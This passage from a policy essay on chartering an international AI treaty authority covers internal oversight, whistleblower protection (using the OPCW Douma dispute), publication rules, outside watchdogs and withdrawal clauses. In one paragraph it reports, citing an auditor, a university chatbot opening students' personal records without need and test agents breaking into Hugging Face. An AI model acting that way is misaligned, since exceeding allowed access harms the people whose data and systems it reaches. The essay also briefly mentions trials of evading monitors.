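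The OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, ordered an inquiry in July 2019. His own deputy, Odette Melono, told member states that she had led it with the help of two outside investigators (Melono, 2020, *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General*). The investigators interviewed 29 witnesses, but Inspectors A and B declined to take part. The inquiry concluded that both had deliberately breached confidentiality. It also found that Inspector A had written a personal document without access to all the evidence, and that Inspector B had never visited the sites in Douma and had left the organization in August 2018, before the team did most of its work (Arab News' *Russian denials of Syria chemical attack undermined by inquiry*).

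Critics replied that the inquiry did not address the substance of the inspectors' claims. *OPCW Tries to Discredit Whistleblowers in Response to Douma Leaks* (2020), published on an anti-war website, makes this objection bluntly. The critics were right about the inquiry's scope, since the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) covered who had disclosed what. Inspector B's limited role also doesn't show that he was wrong.

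In January 2023, the separate OPCW team that identifies the users of chemical weapons supported the organization's original finding. It reported reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders, killing 43 people whom it could name. The team also considered the theory that the attack was staged and found no evidence for it. This makes the dissenters' account much less likely. But the team belonged to the same organization, so its report could not satisfy those who wanted an outside review.

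Syria and Russia cited the leaks as proof that the OPCW had manipulated its evidence to justify the American-led strikes, while Western governments stood by the report. In April 2020 Syria sent the OPCW a list of questions about its inquiry and asked it to publish them, according to a *Note Verbal* (2020) from the Syrian Mission to the OPCW.

### What Article X leaves out

Article X(2) of the MIRI draft protects people who report that a state or company has broken the treaty, and it voids non-disclosure agreements that would stop them. It would protect an engineer who reports a secret training run, for example. It does not clearly cover an inspector who reports wrongdoing by the authority itself. A court might interpret it to cover her, but she would have to risk her job before she knew.

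Article X(4) makes her position worse because it gives both founders everything the secretariat receives. If she told the secretariat that an American colleague was passing Chinese code to a company in California, her complaint would go to Washington as well as Beijing.

The founders' scrutiny should catch an official who favours one of them, but it would work badly for problems that both would rather ignore, such as a manager who harasses staff, careless handling of Brazilian data or a danger that neither wants to announce.

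### An oversight office with its own money

The charter should place an oversight office outside the secretariat, so that X(4) would not apply to its files. Like OIOS, the office would handle audit, investigation and evaluation. The parties would appoint its head by a two-thirds vote for a single five-year term. They could remove her only after the three-judge hearing proposed for the director-general, so neither the official she investigates nor the two founders could dismiss her. The charter could also adopt a principle recalled in a 1994 draft of the UN's rules, that a senior post should not, as a general rule, pass from one national of a state to another.

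The head of internal oversight would report to all the parties at once. Like the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services, she would list the recommendations that managers had rejected and the records they had refused to show her. Code and intelligence would go into a secret annex for representatives with security clearance.

The charter could protect the office's budget by fixing it as a share of the authority's spending. At 2% of a budget the size of the IAEA's, the office would receive about $10 million a year, enough for about 53 people at what OIOS spends per employee. A founder could still cut the office's money by refusing to pay its dues, but that would also cut funding for the inspectors. The fixed share could waste money in years with few cases, but that is a small drawback if it keeps the director-general from controlling the budget.

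The founders have reason to accept such an office because each will suspect the other of planting agents on the staff. The United States already presses international organizations to adopt one part of the scheme, whistleblower protection. A US law withholds 15% of American contributions from organizations that have not adopted best practices in this area, though the Heritage Foundation complained in *The U.S. Should Enforce the Law to Improve U.N. Whistle-blower Protections* (2017) that Washington had used this pressure only once.

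### Protecting the person who reports

Staff also need someone to go to when the oversight office is the problem. The charter could let any employee report directly to a member of the review panel, since the members would already have security clearance. It should give the same right to contractors and to officials on loan from governments. About 45% of the UN system's workforce does not have staff status, and Cronin and Afifi found that fewer than half of the policies they reviewed protected these workers.

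Protection should begin on the day a staff member reports wrongdoing. For ninety days, her managers could not dismiss her, move her or let her contract run out without permission from a panel member, who could extend the period. Her government might instead withdraw her security clearance, which would also end her work. The panel could not order China or the United States to restore a clearance, but it could keep her on full pay in a job that does not require one. If she was on loan from her government and it recalled her, the authority could employ her directly until the case ended.

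The next protection is a reversed burden of proof. Normally an employee who claims retaliation has to prove her manager's motive, although the manager holds most of the evidence. Here the organization must instead show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without her report. For example, if an inspector reports that her division chief deleted a test result, and he closes her post six weeks later, the authority would have to produce something like a budget plan, written before her report, that already marked the post for closure.

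Seventeen of the 23 policies that Cronin and Afifi examined contain this burden-shifting rule, but they found that some organizations disregard it in practice. The rule also tends to apply too late. By their definition, a case goes to investigation only if a link between the report and the punishment is "more likely than not", so the employee must largely prove her case before the burden shifts. The charter should set a lower threshold, such as reasonable grounds to suspect a link, and let her appeal to the panel if the oversight office rejects her claim at that stage. The panel's ruling should bind the director-general, because a recommendation might leave her in the same position as Wasserstrom.

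Some poor performers would try to make themselves impossible to dismiss by filing a complaint just before a bad appraisal, and managers will object to the protection on that ground. But a manager who had recorded the problems beforehand could still meet the test, and the charter could treat a knowingly false report as misconduct, as the UN bulletin does.

### A place to record technical dissent

None of these rules would help an engineer who thinks a report is wrong, because whistleblower policies protect people who report misconduct, and a colleague's honest mistake is not misconduct. Nearly a quarter of the 17 personal cases in Cronin and Afifi's review began as disagreements about policy or procedure. All of those complainants said they suffered severe retaliation, and most took their dispute to governments or the press. In the survey, only half of respondents agreed that they could dissent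 without fear of retaliation.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a procedure that a charter could adapt. Its employees can file a "differing professional opinion", which a panel reviews. A clause for inspectors might read:

> Any person who worked on a technical report may attach a written dissent. The head of the inspection shall answer it in writing within five days. The dissent and the answer shall go to every body that receives the report. A dissent does not delay the report, and no one may penalise a person for filing one.

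Under such a rule, the OPCW's member states would have received Inspector A's assessment with the Douma report on 1 March 2019, along with the team's reasons for disagreeing with it. Instead, they read it on a website ten weeks later, with no response from the team. Russia and Syria would still have quoted the assessment, but they could not have said that the OPCW had hidden it.

The rule could also help a cheating state. If inspectors found a hidden data centre in China, Beijing might tell its nationals on the team to dissent, and Washington could do the same in an American case. The technical assessors who decide the facts should therefore weigh the reasons in a dissent and ignore how many people signed it. Dissenters should also declare any instructions or payments from a government.

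### Reporting without leaking

Inspectors promise secrecy because states would not admit them otherwise, but that promise can conflict with reporting wrongdoing. For companies, Article X(2) deals with this conflict by voiding the confidentiality agreement. Doing the same for the authority's own staff would be reckless, because they would know the training methods of every major developer. A leaked method would help others evade the treaty's limits, and nobody could make it secret again.

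The charter can let staff report anything while limiting who may hear secrets. Secrecy rules would not apply to what an inspector told the oversight office or the panel, including code and intelligence. Giving the same material to a newspaper or a foreign government would remain misconduct. If the panel had not responded within sixty days, she could speak publicly about matters that involve no protected secret, such as a manager who accepted a job offer from a developer he was inspecting.

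The hardest case is when staff are told to keep a danger secret. Suppose tests show an approved model can help people make a biological weapon, and the director-general suppresses the result with both founders' consent. The inspector would tell the panel, which could inform every party's cleared representative within days. If the panel did nothing and she went to the press, the staff tribunal should be able to excuse her, provided she had tried the internal channels first and disclosed no more than necessary. This defence would tempt some people to leak too early, but without it, she would be punished for giving the kind of warning the authority exists to give.

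National law could still punish an inspector for reporting wrongdoing through the proper channel. A Chinese inspector who described a Chinese site to the panel might break her country's secrecy laws, and an American could face a similar charge. Officials of international organizations usually have immunity for official acts, so the charter should define reporting to the oversight office or the panel as an official act. This would give the inspector a defence in court, but it would not protect her from informal pressure on her family or on her career after she went home.

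## What the authority must publish and how outsiders can check it

People outside the authority, including companies, parties without a council seat and the public, depend on what it publishes and what they can find out for themselves. If the secretariat decided what to publish, it would be tempted to release its successes and withhold its mistakes, so the charter should specify what must be published and when.

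### A schedule for publication

The authority should keep a record secret only as long as releasing it would do harm. Developers have to obey the list of approved training techniques, so the authority should publish it at once. An inspection report may describe the layout of a working data centre, but that description reveals much less once the owner has replaced the AI chips, which usually last only a few years. The schedule below applies this test to the authority's main records, with suggested dates.

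| What the authority publishes | When | What it withholds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training limits, approved techniques and the boundaries of banned research, with reasons for each change | The day a rule takes effect | Details that would teach a banned method |
| Council votes | Within 30 days, or 90 for inspection requests | The site's location and the intelligence behind the request |
| Numbers of inspections, refusals and paused runs, by country | Every three months | Company names |
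| False alarms, and the results of trials in which testers try to evade the monitors | Once a year | How the testers hid |
| Budget, unpaid dues and gifts; staff by nationality and former employer | Once a year | Names, and any group of fewer than five people |
| Case files | Five years after a case closes | Code, models, informants' names and intelligence from states |

The authority needs to publish the votes of its two-member council. Otherwise China, for example, could block an American request for an inspection without anyone outside the council learning of it. Since 2022 the UN General Assembly has held a debate within ten working days of each Security Council veto. Vetoes were still not rare in 2024, but the practice obliges the state that cast the veto to defend it in front of other governments.

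Companies and governments will claim that nearly everything is secret, so the charter also needs a rule for settling those claims:

> The Authority shall publish each item on the schedule by its due date. It may withhold a passage only to protect a trade secret, a security secret or a person's identity, and shall state how much it has withheld and on which ground. Anyone may ask the Review Panel to examine that decision.

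A company that objected to the release of a passage would have thirty days to give its reasons. If it gave none, the authority would publish the passage.

### What the MIRI draft would disclose

Articles II to XV of the MIRI draft do not require regular reports to the public. The secretariat need not publish its accounts, the number of inspections or the list of techniques that developers must follow. The council must explain proposed amendments to the parties, and a national agency in each country must tell researchers which fields are restricted. The secretariat may give parties a summary of its tests on AI models but does not have to.

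The draft requires only a state that takes protective action to address a statement to the general public. After a strike on a data centre, the public would therefore get the attacker's account, while the council could keep its review secret. A better rule would require the council to publish its review, with the target state's reply, on a fixed date.

For all other information, Article XIII(3) lets the director-general share details with parties or the public if she thinks this "may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction" from advanced AI. This is a weak basis for accountability, because an overspent budget or a run of false alarms has no obvious connection with extinction. A model that could help someone attack a hospital's computers might not qualify either. Where the clause does apply, it constrains her little, because she needs to believe only that release "may" be necessary,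 and the company whose secrets she releases has no right to be heard.

The clause also permits a warning without requiring one. Either founder could learn of a bad result through Article X(4) and veto its release. Because the founders can together dismiss the director-general, the director-general would have strong reason to ask them first.

When disclosure is optional, as in the AI industry, incidents can stay hidden. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, the AI auditor August (2026) describes a university chatbot that opened students' personal records without needing them. The engineers fixed it but kept no official record, and she learned of it only because the university had hired her. She also notes that OpenAI's internal teams had seen warning signs for weeks before anyone outside learned that its test agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. She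 wants the law to set a deadline for incident reports and require independent audits that cover testing environments. She earns her living from audits, so she could benefit if they were required, but her argument for a deadline does not depend on that interest.

The charter could require the director-general to warn all parties within 48 hours, and the public within seven days, if tests showed a dangerous ability from a list agreed in advance. No council member could veto the warning. The company whose system was tested would have a day to point out trade secrets. The warning would describe the danger but leave out the method. The same deadlines could apply to the authority's own near misses, such as an inspector losing an encrypted laptop and then recovering it.

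### Restricted reports that leak

The IAEA is one model for reporting on inspections. It restricts its most sensitive reports, such as those on Iran's nuclear programme, to member states. News agencies often obtain them within hours, and the board later releases some of them. Each year the agency also publishes its conclusions for broad groups of states, but restricts the full report behind them. Scher and colleagues point out that the confidentiality clause in the IAEA's statute has not stopped it from publishing regular and detailed reports on its field. But much of what the public learns about individual states under suspicion still comes from leaks.

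A diplomat who leaks part of a confidential nuclear inspection report chooses what the public sees first. He can show a journalist the paragraph about unexplained uranium and leave out the one about improved access. Confidentiality is still useful because an inspected state may answer more frankly in private, and a premature accusation is hard to withdraw. An AI charter could keep reports confidential while the accused state replied, then publish the report and the reply together fourteen days after the council received them. Diplomats would still leak, but readers could soon check the leaks against the full text.

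### Shared data and the alleged Chinese nuclear test

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. Its organization in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network that monitors the ground, sea and air for explosions and samples the air for radioactive traces. Every member state can receive the network's data as well as the staff's analysis, so a government that distrusts the staff can redo the analysis itself. More than a thousand institutions use the data, and researchers can apply for access.

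In 2026 governments and researchers had reason to do so. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026) reports that on 6 February an American under secretary of state, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. DiNanno said that China had hidden its testing by decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, replied the same day that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion. According to CTBTO (2026), the network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more and detected all six tests that North Korea declared. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published an interview in which China's ambassador in Vienna cited Floyd's reply in the country's defence.

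On 17 February another American official gave a time of 9:18 GMT and a magnitude of 2.75. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that the signal came from a remote station in Kazakhstan. Floyd then disclosed that the network had recorded two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart, and CTBTO said its data alone were not enough to determine their cause with confidence. Floyd's two statements are consistent, but someone who read only the first could have thought the network had recorded nothing. An AI authority that clears a state should publish any ambiguous readings along with its conclusion.

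Several outsiders then examined the evidence. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a pattern of waves that an explosion could produce. It cautioned that earthquakes can look similar when only one good station has recorded them, and it could neither confirm nor refute the American claim, Liang reports. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese research institute JIIA, notes that the CTBTO's coordinates are well over 100 kilometres from China's test site at Lop Nur, though NORSAR thought its own data could not fix the location precisely.

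In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez, analysts at a Washington research centre, compared commercial satellite images from 26 March and 25 June 2020. They saw no significant change around the northern tunnels, but conceded that a test could have left no visible trace or taken place elsewhere on the site.

In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, the seismologist Kitov (2026) compared the network's recordings for 21 to 23 June with those of 76 earlier events in the region, because two tremors from nearly the same place produce similar waves. Kitov says this method can detect signals about ten times weaker than the standard method can. It found 30 candidate events where the official bulletin listed one. Twenty of them fell within the same nine hours of the day, compared with about 11 if they were evenly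 spread, and Kitov took this as a hint of mining. The paper is a preprint, no analyst has reviewed the candidates, and it does not discuss the 9:18 signals. But it shows that a researcher with access to old data can find candidate events that the official bulletin left out.

The dispute remains open because a muffled test could fall far below the network's detection limit. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which estimated that a cavity in rock could make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller. A 300-ton test would then look like one of 7.5 to 15 tons. In salt, it could look up to 70 times smaller, or about 4 tons. Liang says that China's past tests at Lop Nur took place in granite and other rock, while Rodgers and Bermudez think the area's salt is suitable for muffling a test. Seismologists might detect even a few tons by comparing signals with recordings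 of past tests, so the geology could strongly affect whether they detect a muffled one.

A site inspection might have settled the question, but the treaty allows one only after it enters into force, which requires nine more ratifications, including those of the United States and China. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish research institute PISM, concludes that this delay and the lack of inspections make an objective answer hard to reach. It also infers from the silence of authorised members of the US Congress that the American intelligence was strong, but this is weak evidence because they may have other reasons to say nothing. The shared data stopped either government from claiming that the network had proved its case, though they did not show who was right.

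An AI authority could not be as open as the test-ban organization, because detailed power readings from a data centre may expose a company's work, whereas seismic recordings reveal little about a country's industry. But it could be as frank about what it might miss. Publishing a blind spot would help cheats hide, and the blind spot would be worse for AI. Liang reports that nuclear explosions under 100 tons could help with safety tests and simple weapon designs, but a hidden site with 1,000 H100s could complete an entire prohibited training run in about 12 days. Even so, researchers have already published estimates of which sites are hard to find, so a determined government would learn little from an overall figure for the blind spot that it could not work out itself. Parties could use that figure to judge whether the inspectorate was improving.

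Outsiders also need to know what they are measuring. Rodgers and Bermudez complain that the test-ban treaty never defined a nuclear test, although Liang says the negotiators all understood the term to cover any self-sustaining chain reaction. The MIRI draft is more precise about training runs. It counts total operations or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so two analysts with the same records should reach the same total.

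### Groups that watch treaties

Some treaties depend heavily on private watchdogs. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty has no standing inspectorate, so in 1998 a coalition of campaign groups founded the Landmine Monitor, whose researchers report on each country's use, stockpiles and clearance of mines. The treaty also requires governments to file their own reports, which the researchers can check. In November 2013 Yemen's government admitted that the treaty had been violated in 2011, after Human Rights Watch, a member of the coalition, documented mines near a Yemeni army base.

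VERTIC, a nonprofit in London, focuses on whether inspection systems can work. In 2000 it brought together an independent commission of experts, which concluded that the nuclear test ban would be verifiable.

Outsiders can also clear a state that is wrongly suspected. In August 1997 American officials suspected that Russia had carried out a nuclear test on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Seismologists outside government used openly available recordings to show that the tremor came from under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the test site. That November, a panel the CIA had asked to review the evidence agreed that the tremor was not a nuclear explosion.

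Outside groups can also be badly wrong. In 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, revealed a secret nuclear site at Natanz, which turned out to be a uranium enrichment plant. In February 2015 it announced another secret enrichment site near Tehran and showed a photograph of a heavy door at the site. Researchers soon found the same photograph on the website of an Iranian company that sells safes. The group's earlier success did not make its later claim reliable. Outsiders could test that claim only because the group had published its evidence.

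### What outsiders can see of a data centre

The research group Epoch AI combines satellite images with permits and company announcements to estimate the size of the largest AI data centres. Cooling equipment on and around the buildings gives an idea of how much power a site can use. Estimates of computing capacity are less certain because newer chips do more work per watt. An analyst who got the power exactly right but assumed chips half as efficient as the real ones would miss half the computing capacity.

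Scher and colleagues expect sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents to stand out because of their size, electrical substations and heat. They note that even public satellite images show the transmission lines that feed aluminium smelters, which use comparable amounts of power. An operator could bury the lines, but satellite images would probably show the digging. An outsider could not tell from the lines alone whether an old smelter now housed chips, so an inspector would have to go inside to check.

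Smaller sites are much harder to find. A single H100 draws about 700 watts, so 1,000 of them need 0.7 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to distinguish from the power use of an ordinary factory. Scher and colleagues rate satellite images as only somewhat useful at that size and no help at 100 chips. They also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would fill a hundred sites of 1,000 chips, none of which would appear in an honest sales record. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory onwards rather than search for secret buildings. Private groups can do little of this tracking without access to sales records.

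Public counts of AI supercomputers are also incomplete. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues published a dataset in 2025 that, by their estimate, covered only 10% to 20% of the total performance of the world's AI supercomputers. Scher and colleagues use it to project how quickly governments could locate the chips, so gaps in outsiders' data already affect the design of the treaty.

The authority could make outside checks far more useful by publishing the location and approximate capacity of each declared site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Analysts could then look for large sites missing from the list and for declared sites that had grown. Governments might object that the list would help an attacker choose targets, though companies have publicly announced many of these sites and foreign intelligence services can probably find the rest. For smaller or military sites, the authority could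 publish national totals. Inspectors would still have to check what the chips were doing, since the published information would not show it.

### Rights that give outsiders influence

Publishing information has little effect if the authority can ignore the people who read it. The MIRI draft gives companies, universities and campaign groups no way into the council's discussions. The Mine Ban Treaty, by contrast, allows private organizations to attend its meetings as observers. Even without a vote, observers benefit from hearing the arguments and being able to speak to delegates between sessions.

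States that control admission can keep critics out. At the UN, a committee of 19 governments screens private groups that want official access. In 2016 it refused the Committee to Protect Journalists after years of delay, and a larger UN body reversed the decision. The AI authority's charter should set the conditions for observer status and let the review panel decide disputed applications. Observers could attend general debates but would have to leave when the council discussed secret evidence.

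A right to an answer would matter more. Under the Aarhus Convention, a European treaty on environmental information and justice, members of the public can complain to an independent committee that a state has broken the rules, and the state has five months to respond. An AI authority could answer within ninety days. If a university group sent satellite images of a suspicious building, the secretariat might reply that it had visited and found a cold-storage warehouse. If secrecy ruled out that much detail, it could still confirm that it had checked and let a panel member see the file. The secretariat could reject repeated claims that contained no new evidence, so that campaigners could not take up its staff's time with them.

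Watchdogs also need funding from sources they do not monitor. The Landmine Monitor and VERTIC rely heavily on government grants, which a government can end after an unwelcome report. Grants from the authority would make its critics depend on it, and technology companies are unsuitable funders because they want influence over the limits. The parties could instead endow a separate trust when the treaty takes effect. A $60 million fund paying out 4% a year would provide $2.4 million, enough for 16 analysts at $150,000 each. Trustees from several regions would award five-year grants, and governments could not withdraw their contributions.

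Legal protection is harder to secure. In 2004 a Russian court sentenced Igor Sutyagin, an arms researcher, to 15 years in prison for passing military information to foreigners, although he maintained that he had used only open sources. The MIRI draft protects people who report violations to the coalition or to a party, but not people who publish their evidence. It could even expose them to prosecution, because it bans publishing research on training methods designed to evade the limits. An engineer who explained publicly how a developer could slip past the monitors might break that rule while trying to help. The charter could say:

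> No Party may punish a person for publishing information about compliance with this Treaty that the person lawfully obtained from public sources. Reporting a method of evasion to the Review Panel is not Banned Research.

The founders would lose nothing by adopting the second sentence, since the panel could keep the method secret. Governments that imprison researchers would probably ignore the first sentence, so it would mainly help people in countries with independent courts.

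### Watchdogs with gaps, sponsors or mistakes

Outsiders could check American data centres more easily than Chinese ones, because American companies publish more about their sites and permits are easier to find in the United States. Beijing could fairly complain that outsiders knew more about its secrets than about Washington's in one field, or less in another. The list of declared sites would reduce the difference, because every party would have to provide the same facts.

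Governments can also limit which satellite images reach the public. In October 2001, during the war in Afghanistan, the United States bought exclusive rights to the sharpest commercial satellite images of the country. The MIRI draft forbids parties from interfering with one another's satellites but does not protect private ones. A charter could bar parties from buying up or blocking images of declared sites, except briefly during a military emergency.

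Readers should know when a state has funded a report, though the funding doesn't make the report false. Observer status could require a group to name its larger donors, publish its methods and correct its errors in public. The authority should treat a watchdog's claim as a reason to ask questions and never as proof of a breach. If five groups base their reports on the same satellite picture, the assessors should count those reports as one piece of evidence.

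A group that knowingly submits false evidence should lose its observer status, but only after a hearing before the review panel. Otherwise, a founder could use a group's honest mistake about a warehouse to expel the analysts most likely to find the founder's hidden data centre.

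## Leaving the treaty

If the authority does not correct an abuse, even after outsiders have published the evidence, a party to the treaty can still threaten to leave. In a 1970 book, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people can respond to an organization that serves them badly. They can use their voice, by complaining and pressing for change, or they can exit. Officials usually take complaints more seriously from members who might leave.

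*Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) applies the distinction between leaving an organization and trying to change it from within to international agreements. The United States left the International Labour Organization in the 1970s and UNESCO in the 1980s, withdrew its funding, and rejoined each after the organization had changed. An AI authority could lose members in the same way. If inspectors passed Brazilian code to American companies, for example, Brazil could leave. The authority would then lose access to Brazil's data centres, and other parties would ask why Brazil had left.

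But a government may also leave because it wants to build what the treaty forbids, and it can give the same reasons as a government that the authority has wronged. Helfer points out that a state that uses a withdrawal clause, unlike one that cheats, acts lawfully and in public. The other parties would much rather receive a notice of withdrawal than discover a hidden data centre. Drafters therefore have to deter a government that wants to build what is forbidden from leaving, without making cheating more attractive than withdrawal.

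### How often states leave

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) gives the fullest count of withdrawals. It found 387 between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, with no rise in recent years. The count relies mainly on news reports, so it may miss little-publicized departures from obscure bodies. By some calculations, states do not carry out about 90% of their threats to leave. About half of those that leave come back.

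States are more likely to leave when their policies have diverged from other members' policies, or when their power is declining and they expect to bargain from a weaker position later. If that pattern held for AI, a founder whose lead in chips was shrinking would have a reason to leave early. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also found that states do not leave organizations with strong enforcement more often than others, which is encouraging for an inspectorate. But few of the organizations they studied restrict a weapon that a state could build if it left.

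Leaving a treaty does a state modest harm. *Exit from International Organizations* (2025) reports that investors see more political risk in a country after it withdraws, but that states leaving economic organizations suffer limited material losses on average. A working paper by Averell Schmidt found that a treaty's other members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with the departing state over the next seven years. Harm on that scale would matter little to a great power that expected to build superintelligence first.

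Scher and colleagues worry that if one country left an AI treaty to race ahead, others would follow. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found such a series of exits unusual, but a shared threat can cause one. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the Mine Ban Treaty because Russia, which had never joined, was using mines in Ukraine. An AI treaty could unravel in the same way if a capable state stayed outside it.

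The departure of a founding member also makes an organization more likely to collapse, and the United States, one of the authority's two founders, has been leaving many international bodies. It left the World Health Organization in January 2026, a year after giving notice and with dues unpaid. That same month, President Trump announced plans to leave 66 international bodies, about half of them in the UN system. The United States will leave UNESCO for the third time on 31 December 2026. But according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, the list of 66 included only a handful of the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organizations to which the country belongs. The list did not include the IAEA or the OPCW.

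The United States has also used notice of withdrawal as a bargaining tool. In 2018 it gave notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rates that postal services pay each other. The other members agreed to terms that lowered its costs, and it cancelled its withdrawal before the waiting period ended. A founding state of the AI authority could likewise use a year's notice to demand a higher training threshold for its companies.

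### What existing clauses require

| Treaty | Notice | Condition for leaving | Departures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three months | The state decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests | North Korea, 2003 (disputed) |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | As above | None |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Six months | As above | United States, 2019 |
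| Outer Space Treaty | One year | None | None |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | As above for extraordinary events, and the state must not be in an armed conflict | None |
| MIRI draft | 12 months | As above for extraordinary events, and the state must give up or disable its chips | Not in force |

The leaving state judges for itself whether events are extraordinary, so the condition mostly obliges it to give a reason.

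North Korea used the Non-Proliferation Treaty's withdrawal clause twice. In early 1993 IAEA inspectors found that its account of its plutonium did not match their samples, and the agency asked to inspect two more sites. North Korea gave notice in March. After talks with the United States, it suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect, and under a 1994 deal it froze its plutonium production for about eight years. In January 2003, after the deal had collapsed, it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, saying it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The other parties have never agreed on whether it left. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

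The Non-Proliferation Treaty's three-month notice period gave diplomats time to reach an agreement with North Korea in 1993, but the withdrawal clause did not make North Korea wait another three months when it resumed its withdrawal in 2003. Scher and colleagues cite the UN sanctions that followed North Korea's 2006 nuclear test as a precedent for acting against a former party, though they accept that the sanctions did not stop the weapons programme.

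The end of the INF Treaty shows that a state can accuse another of breaking a treaty while also wanting to build what the treaty bans. The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so no neutral inspector could settle the matter. The United States gave notice in February 2019 and left on 2 August. Sixteen days later it tested a missile of the type the treaty had banned. In 2025 Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by its remaining self-imposed limits on deploying such missiles.

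Iran may be the next state to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though it had not given notice by late November 2026. UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT* reported that members of parliament had registered ten such proposals and that Iran's leadership had not publicly responded. In October the foreign ministry promised that Iran would keep its obligations as long as it remained a member, according to Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* (2026). TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* reported that on 23 November the head of parliament's security commission said parliament would urgently pass a withdrawal bill once the state had decided to leave.

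Some of this is probably bargaining, since Qatar has been trying to restart talks between Tehran and Washington. But Iran also has a serious grievance, because Israel and the United States bombed it in 2025 and again from February 2026, while it was a member. A government has less reason to stay in a treaty if membership does not protect it from attack. Parties to the MIRI draft would have the same reason to doubt that membership protects them, because the draft permits protective action against members and outsiders on the same evidence.

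### A forbidden run in 23 days

Suppose a party with 100,000 H100-equivalents gives notice. At 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second each, they perform 9.9 × 10^19 together. Training seldom uses chips fully, so assume half that rate. A run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the prohibited level, would take

10^26 ÷ (4.95 × 10^19) ≈ 2.02 million seconds, or about 23 days.

The chips would pass the prohibited level of 10^24 operations in under six hours. A 23-day training run would fit nearly four times into the Non-Proliferation Treaty's three-month notice period for withdrawal, and more than fifteen times into the MIRI draft's 12-month period. Even a party with 6,400 chips could finish such a run within a year.

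A leaving state must keep its obligations until the last day, so training during the notice period would break the treaty. But the chips would be on its own territory and it could expel the inspectors, so a notice period alone would not protect other states. North Korea expelled inspectors about two weeks before it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

Finke recommends a withdrawal period of only four months because he worries that a country outside the treaty could obtain enough chips for a frontier training run and start building a data centre. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, and he wants the parties to be free to respond before the data centre is finished. If no outsider could compete, he would leave out the withdrawal clause. Scher and colleagues would stop the outsider by force if necessary, so they see no need to let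 the parties race it.

Leaving may also become more dangerous the longer the treaty has been in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rivals that stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, with each country's stock doubling every six months. A country six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with its paused rival if it started when the pause began, 8.6 months if it started a year later, and 5.7 months if it started after two years. Gan chose these inputs for illustration, and the decline would be slower if a governing council capped chip production. Even so, a notice period that is adequate at first could later become too short.

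The charter can use the notice period better if it starts only after the chips can no longer do large training runs:

A notice of withdrawal takes effect, and the notice period begins, only when inspectors confirm that the withdrawing Party has cut the high-speed links between its covered chips. A Party that revokes its notice may restore the links, but any later notice runs for the full period.

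Hospitals and companies could keep running existing models over the slower links during the year. The last sentence closes the gap that North Korea used. A government could still refuse to cut the links and leave anyway, but the other parties would know on the first day that it was breaking the treaty.

### What Article XV leaves of the right

Article XV of the MIRI draft recognises each party's right to withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty". A withdrawing party must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, help to show that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. It must either place every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and its advanced chip-making equipment under control approved by the governing council, or make them permanently inoperable. After withdrawing, it still faces protective action if there is credible evidence that it is working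 towards superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues write that they found nothing like the surrender of equipment in earlier withdrawal clauses. The nearest precedent is a 2009 Security Council resolution that encouraged countries exporting nuclear equipment to reserve a right to demand it back if the buyer left its safeguards agreement. That right covers only what the exporter supplied, whereas Article XV would also require a country to surrender chips it had made itself.

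The proposal argues that the agreement "needs barriers to withdrawal" because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. It presents the surrender of chips as a way to make an attack on the departing state less likely. If its premise about superintelligence is right, no state can have a right to leave and then build one. That argument supports removing the departing state's ability to train models, but Article XV also takes away the machines on which its companies run harmless ones.

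For most parties, the right to leave on these terms is hardly a check on the authority. If Brazil left, for example, it would escape foreign auditors and the duty to punish researchers, but it would lose its AI industry. The authority would lose no income, because only council members pay for the regular budget, and it would have little left to inspect in Brazil once the large clusters were gone. An official who had mistreated Brazil could therefore be fairly sure that Brazil would stay.

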